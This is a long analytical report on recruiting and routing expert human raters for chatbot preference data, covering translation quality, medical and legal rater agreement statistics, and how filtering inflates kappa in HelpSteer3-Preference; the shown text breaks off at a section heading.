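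Language models used as raters can fail to penalize translations in the wrong dialect. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) estimate that 60% of the English-to-Egyptian Arabic translations they examined were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Human raters gave these zero, as their instructions required. Language models with the same instructions scored them highly because the meaning was right. Agreement among the humans (alpha) was above 0.90, but agreement between models and humans was negative. Many Egyptians read Standard Arabic, so a score of zero overstates the harm. But a developer who relied on those models would not have learned that the system was writing the wrong kind of Arabic.

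Natural phrasing depends on local habits that a dictionary doesn't record. For *HealMed* (2026), a medical test set in nine languages, clinicians described how they use technical terms. A Japanese clinician wanted most terms in Japanese but expected English abbreviations for laboratory tests. A Thai clinician preferred English for many terms because they have no settled Thai equivalent. Whether an English word is a fault can therefore depend on the language.

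The correct answer can also depend on the country. Gabriel and colleagues point out that Nigeria's guidelines forbid chloroquine for falciparum malaria. An answer based on an old or foreign source could therefore recommend the wrong drug, even if its Hausa is perfect. The tenancy question is harder because Hausa speakers live in several countries with different housing laws.

Reusing English labels doesn't solve these problems. Suppose a developer takes a labeled pair of English answers, translates both into Hausa and keeps the label. The English label is right 85% of the time, but translation reverses the true order of the answers in 10% of pairs, for example by garbling the dose in the better one. The label is then right 78% of the time (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1). That figure doesn't measure whether the translations sound natural. If both read like English put into Hausa word for word, the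 label may still be a fair comparison, but no number of such pairs will teach a model to write natural Hausa.

Developers do use translated data as a shortcut. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model trained on Hausa safety preferences translated and adapted from an English dataset. According to the paper, the data may underrepresent local harms. A single language model, rather than a group of native speakers, judged the results.

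Even highly rated translations can affect models' measured accuracy. Medical experts rated the machine translations in *HealMed* at 4.5 or more out of 5 for accuracy in every language, and changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu. Yet replacing the Zulu machine translations with the corrected versions moved models' accuracy on multiple-choice and inference questions up or down by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Some of that is noise, because random increases and decreases don't cancel out when absolute changes are averaged.

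### Translators and crowdworkers

The best measurements of how much a language rater's training matters come from research on machine translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-rated entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. They used 1,418 passages translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each passage had ten translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines.

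Crowdworkers scored every version from 0 to 6. Six professional translators for each language pair used the same scale, and six others marked individual errors, with a penalty of five points for most major errors and one point for most minor ones. Three translators from each group and one crowdworker judged each version. The original WMT ratings came from crowdworkers for Chinese to English, and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German.

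| Human translation | Rank in the original WMT ratings | Rank by crowdworkers | Rank by translators, same scale | Rank by translators marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, version B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, version A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English, version A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English, version B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups of translators rated every human translation above every machine translation. The crowdworkers' favourite English version was by a machine that the translators ranked seventh. On the German versions, the gap between the best human and the best machine was only 0.20 points for crowdworkers, but 1.21 for translators using the same scale. The translators gave more ratings, but that can't explain much of this difference, because each average covers more than a thousand passages.

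The paraphrased German version suggests why the groups differed. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could while keeping its meaning. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to write Hausa that follows English sentence by sentence.

There was no answer key, so the translators' preference for human work may partly reflect professional taste. Still, the two groups ranked the systems almost identically, even though they used different methods. They agreed much less on single passages, which a reward model would be trained on, with a correlation of only about 0.5 between their scores.

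*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) had already found such a gap when it reexamined a claim that a system translated Chinese news as well as people do. The claim rested on ratings by bilingual crowdworkers, while the new test used professional translators and bilinguals without translation qualifications. Freitag and colleagues cite this and later work as evidence that professionals can tell human translation from machine translation when crowdworkers cannot.

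In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) have since tried to find out what makes the difference. They collected two new sets of ratings for English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 round. One came from 13 translators with degrees, experience and good results on a practical test. The other came from native Russian speakers with verified advanced English, who were not required to have a degree or translation experience.

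| Raters | Errors marked per passage | Median time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT raters | 0.65 | 34 seconds |
| Russian speakers with verified English | 3.34 | 2.5 minutes |
| Professional translators | 4.66 | 6.3 minutes |

The Russian speakers followed almost the same procedure as the WMT raters but marked five times as many errors. Checking people's language skills and having them work slowly seems to help a great deal, even when they have no translation degree. The translators marked even more errors, but they also used a different rating scheme and took longer, so their training can't explain the whole difference. The number of errors marked can also differ from the number of true errors. The translators marked 65% of the errors that the Russian speakers had found, and the Russian speakers marked 52% of those the translators had found.

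The best systems in this test beat the human translation on accuracy but not on fluency. If chatbots develop the same way, raters will spend less time catching mistranslated facts and more time judging whether the text sounds right, which requires a better command of the language. Software may do some of this work. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that its best automated evaluator ranked translations better than the less qualified human assessors did, at about a twentieth of the cost of experts. But both these results and the human comparisons are for languages with plenty of text and professional translators.

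### How projects have found raters

Volunteers are one source of raters. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) describes a project by the AI company Cohere's research arm in which fluent speakers wrote prompts and answers, corrected existing ones and rated one another's work. The organisers planned for 101 languages but dropped some that attracted too few contributions. Wolof was not on the original list but was added because its speakers contributed so much. *Aya Model* (2024) classes 30 of the 64 languages that Cohere then used for training as low-resource, so volunteers can supply data that vendors may not.

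But a developer can't decide how much work volunteers do in each language. India had 346 registered contributors, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each. At first, people could sign in only through Discord, a chat service that is unavailable or little used in some countries. The project also awarded points for each contribution and ranked people on a leaderboard, which may have encouraged some to work quickly.

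Research networks can also help a developer find competent speakers, but they don't keep raters on call as a vendor would. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), a study of Hausa speech recognition, credits Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, and HausaNLP with advancing datasets and tests for these languages. The same paper found no earlier published study of medical speech recognition in Hausa.

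Masakhane members also helped produce *AfriMed-QA*, a medical question set that Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) built with contributors from 16 African countries. The team recruited contributors through medical associations, social media and an existing online platform, and checked clinicians' credentials. Non-clinicians judged whether answers to consumers' questions were relevant, helpful and suited to the region, but only clinicians could judge correctness, omissions and possible harm. A chatbot developer could copy this routing by criterion. However, the questions are in English, so the project shows that one can recruit African clinicians, but not that one can recruit them to rate in a particular African language.

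Other projects involve only a few people. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), which covers a language of northeast India, relied on a linguist, a native researcher and one other native speaker.

| Project | People | Languages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset | 2,997 registered contributors | 65 | 204,114 prompts with answers |
| AfriMed-QA | 621 contributors; 379 raters, including 58 clinicians | English | 15,275 questions and 37,435 ratings |
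| HealMed | 23 physicians and medical experts | 9 | 1,000 items per language, with two experts checking each translation |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Two Hausa speakers | Hausa and English | 128 answers, each rated twice |
| Kokborok study | Three raters | Kokborok | 50 translations, each rated three times |

None of these projects collected preference labels for training a reward model. They show how many people a determined team can recruit, but a developer would still have to teach those people to compare chatbot answers.

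### When a language has only two or three raters

Small pools weaken the usual quality checks. The HelpSteer3-Preference rule of keeping the three labels that agree best can't be applied with only two raters. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one professional for each of nine European languages, so there was no second person's work to compare with. If a language's only rater dislikes a common regional word, that preference becomes the standard for the whole language.

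When there are only three raters, the one who disagrees with the other two may be the most like the users. In the Kokborok test, the linguist and the native researcher had a kappa of 0.67, but agreement involving the untrained native speaker was only 0.13. An agreement filter would discard that speaker's ratings. The paper attributes the low agreement to differences in how people use a rating scale, but the two trained raters may instead share a scholarly idea of good Kokborok. Fifty translations and one untrained speaker are too few to tell which explanation is right.

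Simpler instructions can widen the pool of raters. *SSA-COMET* (2025), which covers under-resourced African languages, asked evaluators to mark only additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text. It gave 300 samples to more than one evaluator to check their agreement. But all four error categories concern whether a translation preserves the meaning, so one could pass while sounding unnatural throughout.

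A language model can help identify a bad batch of ratings. For English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translations, Almaghout and colleagues found that agreement between two rounds of professional ratings was near or below zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests something had gone wrong in the round it agreed with less. The model should not decide who is right, though, because in the Egyptian Arabic ratings the humans had followed the rule and the models had not. A third human should look at such conflicts.

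Replacing human raters altogether is riskier, because a model's reliability in one language is a poor guide to its reliability in another. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 and native speakers of ten African languages scored the same 100 samples of tutoring material. The speakers usually gave higher scores than the model, and the gap was smallest for coherence and naturalness. The gaps were larger for Yoruba and Zulu than for some of the other languages.

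HealMed compared a model's scores with medical experts' scores on 45 answers per language. Agreement was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. The Japanese figure may be so low partly because the experts gave nearly every answer high marks, which left little variation in their scores. Still, agreement was highest in Thai, even though less text is available in Thai than in Chinese or Japanese.

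The team made no such check in Swahili or Zulu. The model judge flagged terminology problems in 50% of Swahili answers and 64% of Zulu answers, averaged over ten chatbots, but it scored GPT-5.4 as highly in the lower-resource languages as in the others. Both findings may be right, but no clinician who speaks Swahili or Zulu has confirmed the judge's scores.

### The malaria question in Hausa

The ideal rater for the mother's question about malaria tablets is a clinician who reads Hausa and knows Nigerian practice. If only one or two queries in 100,000 need such a rater, as in the earlier example, collecting 300 of those queries would require searching about 20 million. A chatbot with a billion users would receive that many, so finding the clinician would be harder than finding the queries.

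HealMed shows how scarce these people are. The team found bilingual medical experts to check translations into Swahili and Zulu, but clinicians had too little time to rate chatbot answers in every language. A developer will often have to use a Hausa speaker without medical training, a clinician who reads a translation, or the two as a pair instead. The table shows how each would probably handle four invented faults in an answer to the mother.

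| Fault in the answer | Hausa speaker | Clinician with a translation | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her in good Hausa to stop the tablets now | May miss it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Gives the right advice in garbled Hausa, which the translator tidies up | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Uses a phrase that could mean two tablets a day or two at a time | May notice, but not know that it matters | Sees only the translator's reading | Misses it unless they talk |
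| Recommends chloroquine | May miss it | Catches it if familiar with Nigeria's guidelines | Depends on the clinician |

Only the first of these substitutes has been even roughly tested. Gabriel and colleagues had two fluent Hausa speakers without clinical qualifications score answers about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. For each question, the researchers supplied a point that the answer had to include and a list of forbidden statements, based on national guidelines. In one question, which closely resembled the mother's, a tuberculosis patient who feels well two months into a six-month treatment asks whether to stop.

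With this help, the two speakers reached a kappa of 0.70 on clinical correctness and 0.89 on language quality. On a scale from −1 for a harmful answer to 2 for a correct one, the small models' average fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while the leading model's fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. The second rater scored the small models less harshly but also found a large gap between them and the leading model. The raters could evidently tell dangerous models from a competent one, which is easier than choosing between two competent answers.

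The two speakers agreed much less on whether an answer was harmful, with a kappa of 0.22. They disagreed on 22 of the 128 answers, nearly all of them unintelligible or evasive replies to an emergency. One rater considered such a reply harmful because the reader would get no urgent advice, while the other looked only for harmful content. Clearer instructions might have prevented this. But the study did not compare the speakers with clinicians, so we don't know how many medical errors both speakers missed. For instance, if a list based on guidelines left out what to do when a child vomits a tablet, the speakers would have had no basis for judging that part of an answer.

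No published study seems to have compared clinicians who read translated chatbot answers with clinicians who read the originals. The closest evidence on what a translation might conceal comes from Polish, a much better-resourced language in which developers can find raters with both medical expertise and fluency. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) had medical experts and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mark chatbots' answers to open-ended exam questions. Both could see the official answer. Their agreement on 743 answers had a kappa of 0.649, with the experts accepting 220 and the model 270.

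A senior physician then reviewed cases in which one expert had disagreed with seven unanimous AI judges. Of the 71 usable cases, 14 contained medical terms that don't exist, including hybrids of Polish with English or Latin, and the experts had rejected 12 of them. Ten contained misspelt or wrongly written medical terms, and the experts had rejected nine. The AI judges usually accepted an answer with either kind of error if its meaning was still clear.

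In disputes that weren't about language, the experts rejected all 14 answers that contained the expected information but added something faulty, and accepted 19 of 20 that gave a valid answer to a different reading of the question. One answer could have several faults, so the counts don't prove that a bad term caused any particular rejection. Many of the cases came from an expert the researchers had excluded for unusual ratings, but the pattern for invented and misspelt terms remained without those cases.

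Like the AI judges, a translator would probably work out the intended meaning of an invented term for a drug or disease, and would then write the correct English word. The clinician would then approve an answer that a Polish doctor would have rejected. The translator can also introduce an error, which the clinician would wrongly blame on the chatbot. Asking the translator to leave strange terms as they are and to note every ambiguous phrase would help with both problems, but only a translator who knows some medicine would recognise all such terms and phrases.

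The pair looks like the best substitute, as long as the two people can talk before they choose a label. AfriMed-QA comes closest to this arrangement because it divided the criteria between clinicians and non-clinicians, but the two groups worked separately and in English. Nobody appears to have measured how often such a pair would agree with a clinician who reads the original language.

A developer who can get a few days of a Hausa-speaking clinician's time could run that test. The clinician would rate a few hundred answers that all the substitutes had already rated, and comparing the ratings would show which faults each substitute misses.

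## Agreement studies: how often experts contradict one another

A specialist's label is less useful if the next specialist would have chosen the other answer, but some disagreement is normal even among good raters. If two experts are each right 85% of the time, as the earlier examples assumed, and their errors are independent, they pick the same answer on 74.5% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). Under the same independence assumption, two generalists who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52%. Agreement of about three quarters doesn't prove that experts are 85% accurate, because they can share a mistake, and they can also disagree when neither is wrong. Agreement was much lower in MultiPref, where the two experts disagreed on half the pairs.

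### Physicians judging health answers

OpenAI built HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots handle conversations about health, with the help of 262 physicians. Many of them judged whether chatbots' answers met written criteria, on matters such as when to refer someone to emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%. They then analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each made up of one criterion and one answer. Exactly two raters judged each case in 94% of cases, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

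Physicians therefore agreed on 77.5% of cases, which is above the range of 55% to 75%. That range may come from a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, since one such measure, macro F1, ran from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, and two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, which usually counts as only fair agreement.

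To find out where the differences come from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that treats each label as the sum of an overall average, the physician's leniency, the criterion's difficulty and whatever is left over. They then compared how much each part contributes to the labels' variance.

| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
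| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share is tiny, meaning that a typical physician chose "met" only about 7 percentage points more or less often than average. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of splits by just 0.06 percentage points. A developer would therefore gain little by finding and dismissing strict or lenient doctors.

The criterion's share is larger because some criteria are easier to meet than others, but this difference in difficulty has little to do with disagreement. In a separate model of which cases experts disagreed on, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance.

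Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgments of particular cases. This is too pessimistic, because the remainder also includes real differences between answers, as when a good answer meets a criterion that a bad one fails. With two raters per case, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which the raters disagree, or about 0.11. Disagreement therefore still accounts for a large share of the total variance of 0.18, roughly three fifths.

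### What predicts a split

The test most relevant to routing compared cases in a physician's own specialty with cases outside it. Borgohain and Mariathas found no detectable difference in how often the physicians disagreed, but the test was weak. The dataset doesn't give physicians' specialties, so the researchers inferred each one from the kind of case the physician had graded most often, which on average made up only 42% of that physician's cases. A language model had assigned the cases to specialties, and 41% of the questions fell under family or internal medicine, where many physicians are competent.

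The test also measured agreement, not accuracy, and because every rater was a physician, it provides no evidence about replacing physicians with generalists.

The text of a case didn't help predict splits either. The researchers trained a classifier on embeddings of each question, answer and criterion, and its AUC was 0.485. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen split case higher than a randomly chosen unanimous one, so 0.5 is chance.) Simple features such as length and wording reached 0.58. By contrast, an earlier study that the paper cites predicted expert disagreement about eye scans with an AUC of 0.78. A router that relies on embeddings therefore can't pick out the health answers that need a second physician. The developer would have to buy two labels for each answer and send the splits to a third rater.

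Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. For part of the data, physicians had separately judged whether each question involved uncertainty and whether more information could have resolved it.

| Kind of question | Cases | Split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing facts or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

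Missing facts or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a split (the number of split cases divided by the number of unanimous ones) by 2.55. If a user says only that their kidneys are "weak", for example, one physician may imagine mild damage and another dialysis. True medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, though the margin of error allows for a modest one. Physicians who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty.

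Nobody added the missing facts and had the physicians rate the cases again, so their absence may not be the cause of the disagreement. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, physicians split most often on those about whether an answer asks for more context (30.0%) and least often on those about hedging (19.2%). Questions with missing facts probably have more of the context criteria, which may be harder to apply. The three kinds of question explain only 3.4% of the variation in which cases split, so most disagreement has some other source.

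Mental health experts agree with one another at similar rates. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Despite their disagreements, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from a new model than from an older one.

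Experts also disagree on work unrelated to chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells.

### Lawyers and people with legal training

Professionals can agree on what a good answer should contain and still disagree on whether a particular answer contains it. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks for chatbots and 19,356 criteria for marking the answers. Each criterion had to be true or false, test only one thing and include all the information a marker would need. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But when two experts marked answers from two chatbots on 101 tasks, their kappa was only 0.589, so even carefully drafted criteria evidently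 left a good deal to the marker's judgment.

Two raters caused much of the disagreement in a study of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 120 descriptions of fictional AI systems for *AIReg-Bench*. Three raters from a team of six scored each description from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with an article of the Act. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651. One rater had an average bias of −0.917 points and another had a bias of +0.600. Without those two, alpha was 0.786.

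Marino and colleagues kept both raters' scores because excluding people after seeing the results is an easy way to manufacture agreement, and because the strict rater may have been the best lawyer. The team included law students as well as qualified lawyers, since few people both know the Act well and have time for long annotation work.

The rater's identity probably mattered more here than in HealthBench because a five-point scale leaves room for personal standards that a yes-or-no criterion does not. Preference labels should suffer less from this bias, because a rater who scores every answer one point lower still prefers the same answer.

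The worst disagreement in AIReg-Bench was over a credit-scoring system, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5. A majority vote would record the system as very probably compliant, even if the rater who gave the 1 had noticed a breach that the others overlooked. The raters had to justify their scores in writing, so someone could read the justifications to find out whether this happened.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, used a task closer to preference labelling. Three raters with formal legal training compared 500 pairs of AI-written legal arguments, without knowing which model wrote each, and chose A, B or a tie. Alpha was 0.615. At least two of the three raters chose the same label 96% of the time, but this would happen 78% of the time if they chose labels at random.

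### More time, and expert-written answer keys

Specialists disagree even when they have plenty of time. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on real work tasks, had people from the relevant occupation compare finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders agreed 71% of the time. If one piece in every pair was truly better and the graders' errors were independent, each grader was right about 82% of the time, close to the 85% assumed earlier. But some pairs may have been so evenly matched that either choice was reasonable, in which case the calculation understates the graders' competence.

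In mathematics and science, a question often has one correct answer, so a dispute usually means that somebody is wrong, sometimes the person who wrote the answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard questions, many of them in mathematics and physics, that specialists wrote to test AI. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The review selected text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the error rate for the whole exam could be quite different.

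*HLE-Verified* (2026) classifies the exam's defects by whether they occur in the question, the worked solution or the final answer. For example, a question may omit a necessary assumption, or a later theorem may have made the question invalid. Some solutions look correct but contain an error.

Faulty answer keys matter for routing because developers use questions with known answers to choose and monitor raters. Suppose 16% of the keys are wrong and a physicist who is right 85% of the time never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The physicist would score only 71% (0.85 × 0.84) and might fail the entrance test. A developer should therefore have a second specialist answer each test question without seeing the key. For code, running the program against tests can settle some of these disputes, but only if the tests are right and cover the fault.

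### Why the figures cannot be ranked

These results can't be compared directly. For example, the 71% to 77% agreement among mental-health clinicians doesn't show that they agree more than lawyers, whose alpha is 0.615, because only the alpha is corrected for chance. The size of that correction depends on how often raters use each label. The table shows the kappa for two raters who agree on 75% of answers.

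| Share of answers each rater calls acceptable | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.22 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.02 |

OpenAI published its clinicians' agreement percentages without the share of responses they called desirable, so the percentages could reflect moderate agreement or hardly any beyond chance.

A low kappa can be just as misleading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students checked whether a chatbot's analyses of human-rights cases included each of four required steps. The students agreed 97% of the time, yet kappa was 0.14. They nearly always answered yes, and if 98% of answers are yes, chance alone produces 96% agreement. Kappa then depends on the few items that got a no. The study had too few missing steps to show whether the students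 could tell if a step was there, so the low kappa is not evidence that they couldn't.

The number of labels also matters. If Hu and colleagues' raters used their three labels equally often, an alpha of 0.615 corresponds to raw agreement of about 74%. If the graders in *GDPval* chose each of two options equally often, their 71% corresponds to a kappa of 0.42. The two studies would then differ by three percentage points in raw agreement and by almost 0.2 in chance-corrected agreement. On a five-point scale, the result also depends on whether the statistic counts a 4 and a 5 as a partial or a complete disagreement.

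Agreement also depends on which answers the raters judge. In HealthBench, physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, since a case on which physicians split counts as borderline. The same raters will agree more often on pairs with one strong and one weak answer than on pairs with two strong answers. Discarding contested items raises measured agreement further, as with the 0.89 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference.

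To learn whether specialists agree with one another more than generalists do, a developer should have both groups rate the same answers on the same scale, then calculate the same agreement statistic for each group. Publishing the full table of who gave which label would let others calculate other measures of agreement.

### Causes and remedies

Disagreements with different causes need different remedies. The examples below are two pharmacists' invented disagreements over an answer about gabapentin.

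| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | One pharmacist misreads "twice a day" as "three times a day" | Another rater |
| Unclear criterion | The instructions ask for a "complete" answer but don't mention side effects | A better rubric |
| Missing facts | The user doesn't say how weak the kidneys are, and each pharmacist assumes something different | More context |
| Professional dispute | One would start with a low dose, and the other would try another drug first | Keep the split as information |

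A split label looks the same in all four cases. The easiest way to tell them apart is to have both raters write down their reasons, then show each rater the other's. Raters will usually admit to misreading a word but will stand by a considered objection.

### Adding another rater

Experts make careless errors, some of which the GPQA experts later recognised themselves. A third opinion is a good remedy. If two experts who are each right 85% of the time label every pair and a third decides when they disagree, the final label is right 94% of the time and takes 2.26 expert labels on average. At 10 units per label, the extra cost is worthwhile when a correct label is worth more than about 140 units. A third opinion would therefore suit the drug-dosing query valued at 360 in the earlier example, but not most others.

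An expert may disagree with their own earlier judgment. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia gave the same diagnosis 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician rated a case twice, so nobody knows how many of the disagreements between its physicians come from this kind of inconsistency. A developer can measure it by giving raters a few of their old items again some weeks later.

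Adding another rater helps much less when the query leaves out relevant facts. If it doesn't say how weak the user's kidneys are, a third pharmacist has to guess as the first two did, and the majority vote is then the most common guess.

### Writing a better rubric

Objective criteria can remove nearly all disagreement. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI on professional tasks, three human raters checked things such as calculated values, required fields and formatting rules. Two raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.996. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders each wrote their own rubric before scoring an answer to a business case, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other. The tasks were very different, so the rubrics don't account for the whole gap.

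Lawyers can also agree closely when a court has already decided the legal questions. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to turn Korean court judgments into lists of issues, each with the court's conclusion. Two groups of licensed lawyers then checked whether chatbots' answers to 44 problems covered each issue and reached the same conclusion as the court. Alpha was 0.87. Half of the points depended only on whether the answer predicted the court's final order, which leaves little to dispute and probably raised alpha.

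Lee and colleagues compared this rubric with a single score from 0 to 10 and found better agreement with the rubric. But language models did the rating in that comparison, so it doesn't show how much the rubric helped the lawyers. Also, when a tenant asks about a deposit, there is no judgment to copy from yet.

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) tested a rubric on human experts. A language model split each answer to a question about a contract into self-contained points. Two legal experts then marked every point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and added any that were missing. For comparison, experts also rated whole answers for correctness and relevance on a five-point scale.

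| Quality | Agreement with whole-answer ratings | Agreement with small points |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Agreement on correctness rose by 17 answers out of 150, but it fell for one of the twelve types of contract. These are raw proportions, and most of the answers were entirely correct, so chance accounts for much of both correctness figures. The contrast with relevance still makes sense, because two lawyers checking one factual statement against a contract will usually find the same clause, but splitting up the answer doesn't tell them which statements the client needed.

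In one of the paper's examples, an answer about payment terms contained two correct, relevant points and one marked irrelevant, and it left out a fourth. The scoring formula gives it 0.67 for relevance. If another lawyer marked the third point relevant, the score would be 0.86, even though the two lawyers agreed on every fact.

For preference labels, having raters mark small points therefore looks most useful where accuracy should decide the winner. The developer still has to say how many minor omissions outweigh one serious error. Otherwise two raters could mark every point identically and still choose different answers.

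### Supplying context

The HealthBench results suggest that more context would help when facts are missing, but a developer labelling old chat logs can't go back and ask the user. Earlier messages from the same user sometimes contain the missing fact, but giving raters health profiles like those Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compiled would expose private medical information.

The developer could instead tell both raters to assume moderate kidney disease. This should make them agree, but the reward model's input must then include the same assumption. If the input contains only the original question, the model will learn that one dose suits everyone with weak kidneys. In many cases it would be better for raters to judge whether the answer includes a question about kidney function before recommending a dose. Two pharmacists can judge this without knowing more about the user.

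### Keeping the split

When specialists understand the question and still disagree, reducing their answers to a single label discards accurate information. If they recommend different treatments, a chatbot should learn that both have support. A reward model that learns the spread of opinions, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref, could represent this.

Two raters are too few to measure how opinion within a profession is divided. If the profession is evenly split, two randomly chosen members will disagree half the time, and if it is split 90 to 10, they will still disagree 18% of the time. A disagreement between two pharmacists could reflect a deep dispute or one unusual opinion, and agreement between them doesn't rule out either. Most HealthBench cases had only two raters, so when they split, the data can't show which side most physicians would take. A developer who wants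 that information should buy five or more labels on a small sample of contested queries rather than a third label on every query.

Hu and colleagues recorded a tie whenever neither argument received two of the three votes. A tie could therefore mean that all three raters saw no difference, or that one preferred A, another preferred B and the third was undecided. Researchers should also store the individual votes with the final label, which preserves this distinction and takes almost no extra space.

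## Training experiments: what specialist labels change, and when machines can label instead

A specialist's label is worth its price only if training on it produces a better model. HelpSteer3-Preference offers the most detailed public evidence on this, because it kept the annotator pools' labels separate and trained reward models on individual subsets as well as on combinations.

### The four subsets

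The dataset has 40,476 comparisons of answers from 17 models, in four subsets.

| Subset | Comparisons | Source of queries | Vendor | Entry requirement | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | Scale AI | No specialist requirement | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | WildChat | Scale AI | Relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Work in software engineering | 0.897 |
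| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

The pools also differed in their instructions and in where the raters lived. Wang and colleagues asked code raters to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style, and asked multilingual raters to penalise answers in the wrong language. More than half of the general and STEM raters were in the United States, compared with a quarter of the code raters. Many code raters were in India or Egypt.

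Raters wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "error", appeared in 62% of the explanations for STEM queries, 55% for code, 49% for general and 42% for multilingual. Specialists may pay more attention to accuracy, but STEM queries are also more likely than story requests to have a right answer. The multilingual explanations were shorter, which left less room for these words.

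### Why the reported kappa is so high

Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering for their kappas of 0.86 to 0.90. Filtering alone could produce values almost that high. If three raters ignored the answers and each picked one of the six grades (−3, −2, −1, +1, +2 or +3) at random, about 28% of items would pass the rule, described earlier, that the three closest labels must lie within two points of each other. In 90% of those items, all three labels would favour the same answer, and the weighted kappa across all the items that passed would be 0.83.

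The rule can never drop an item with five labels, because at least three of them must favour the same answer, and labels that favour the same answer cannot differ by more than two points. An item with labels of −3, −2, +1, +2 and +2 would enter the dataset as +2, "B is better", with no record that two raters preferred A. The procedure removes a five-label item only if at least one rater marked it as having no valid answer.

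Filtering may raise measured agreement considerably. In HelpSteer2, Nvidia's previous dataset, the filtered preference labels have a kappa of 0.878, while Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.389 with the contested items left in. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, because the filtered figure comes from direct comparisons and the unfiltered one from differences between separate helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues give no pre-filtering figure for HelpSteer3-Preference, so outsiders can't tell whether its specialists agreed more than its general raters did.

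### What each subset taught a reward model

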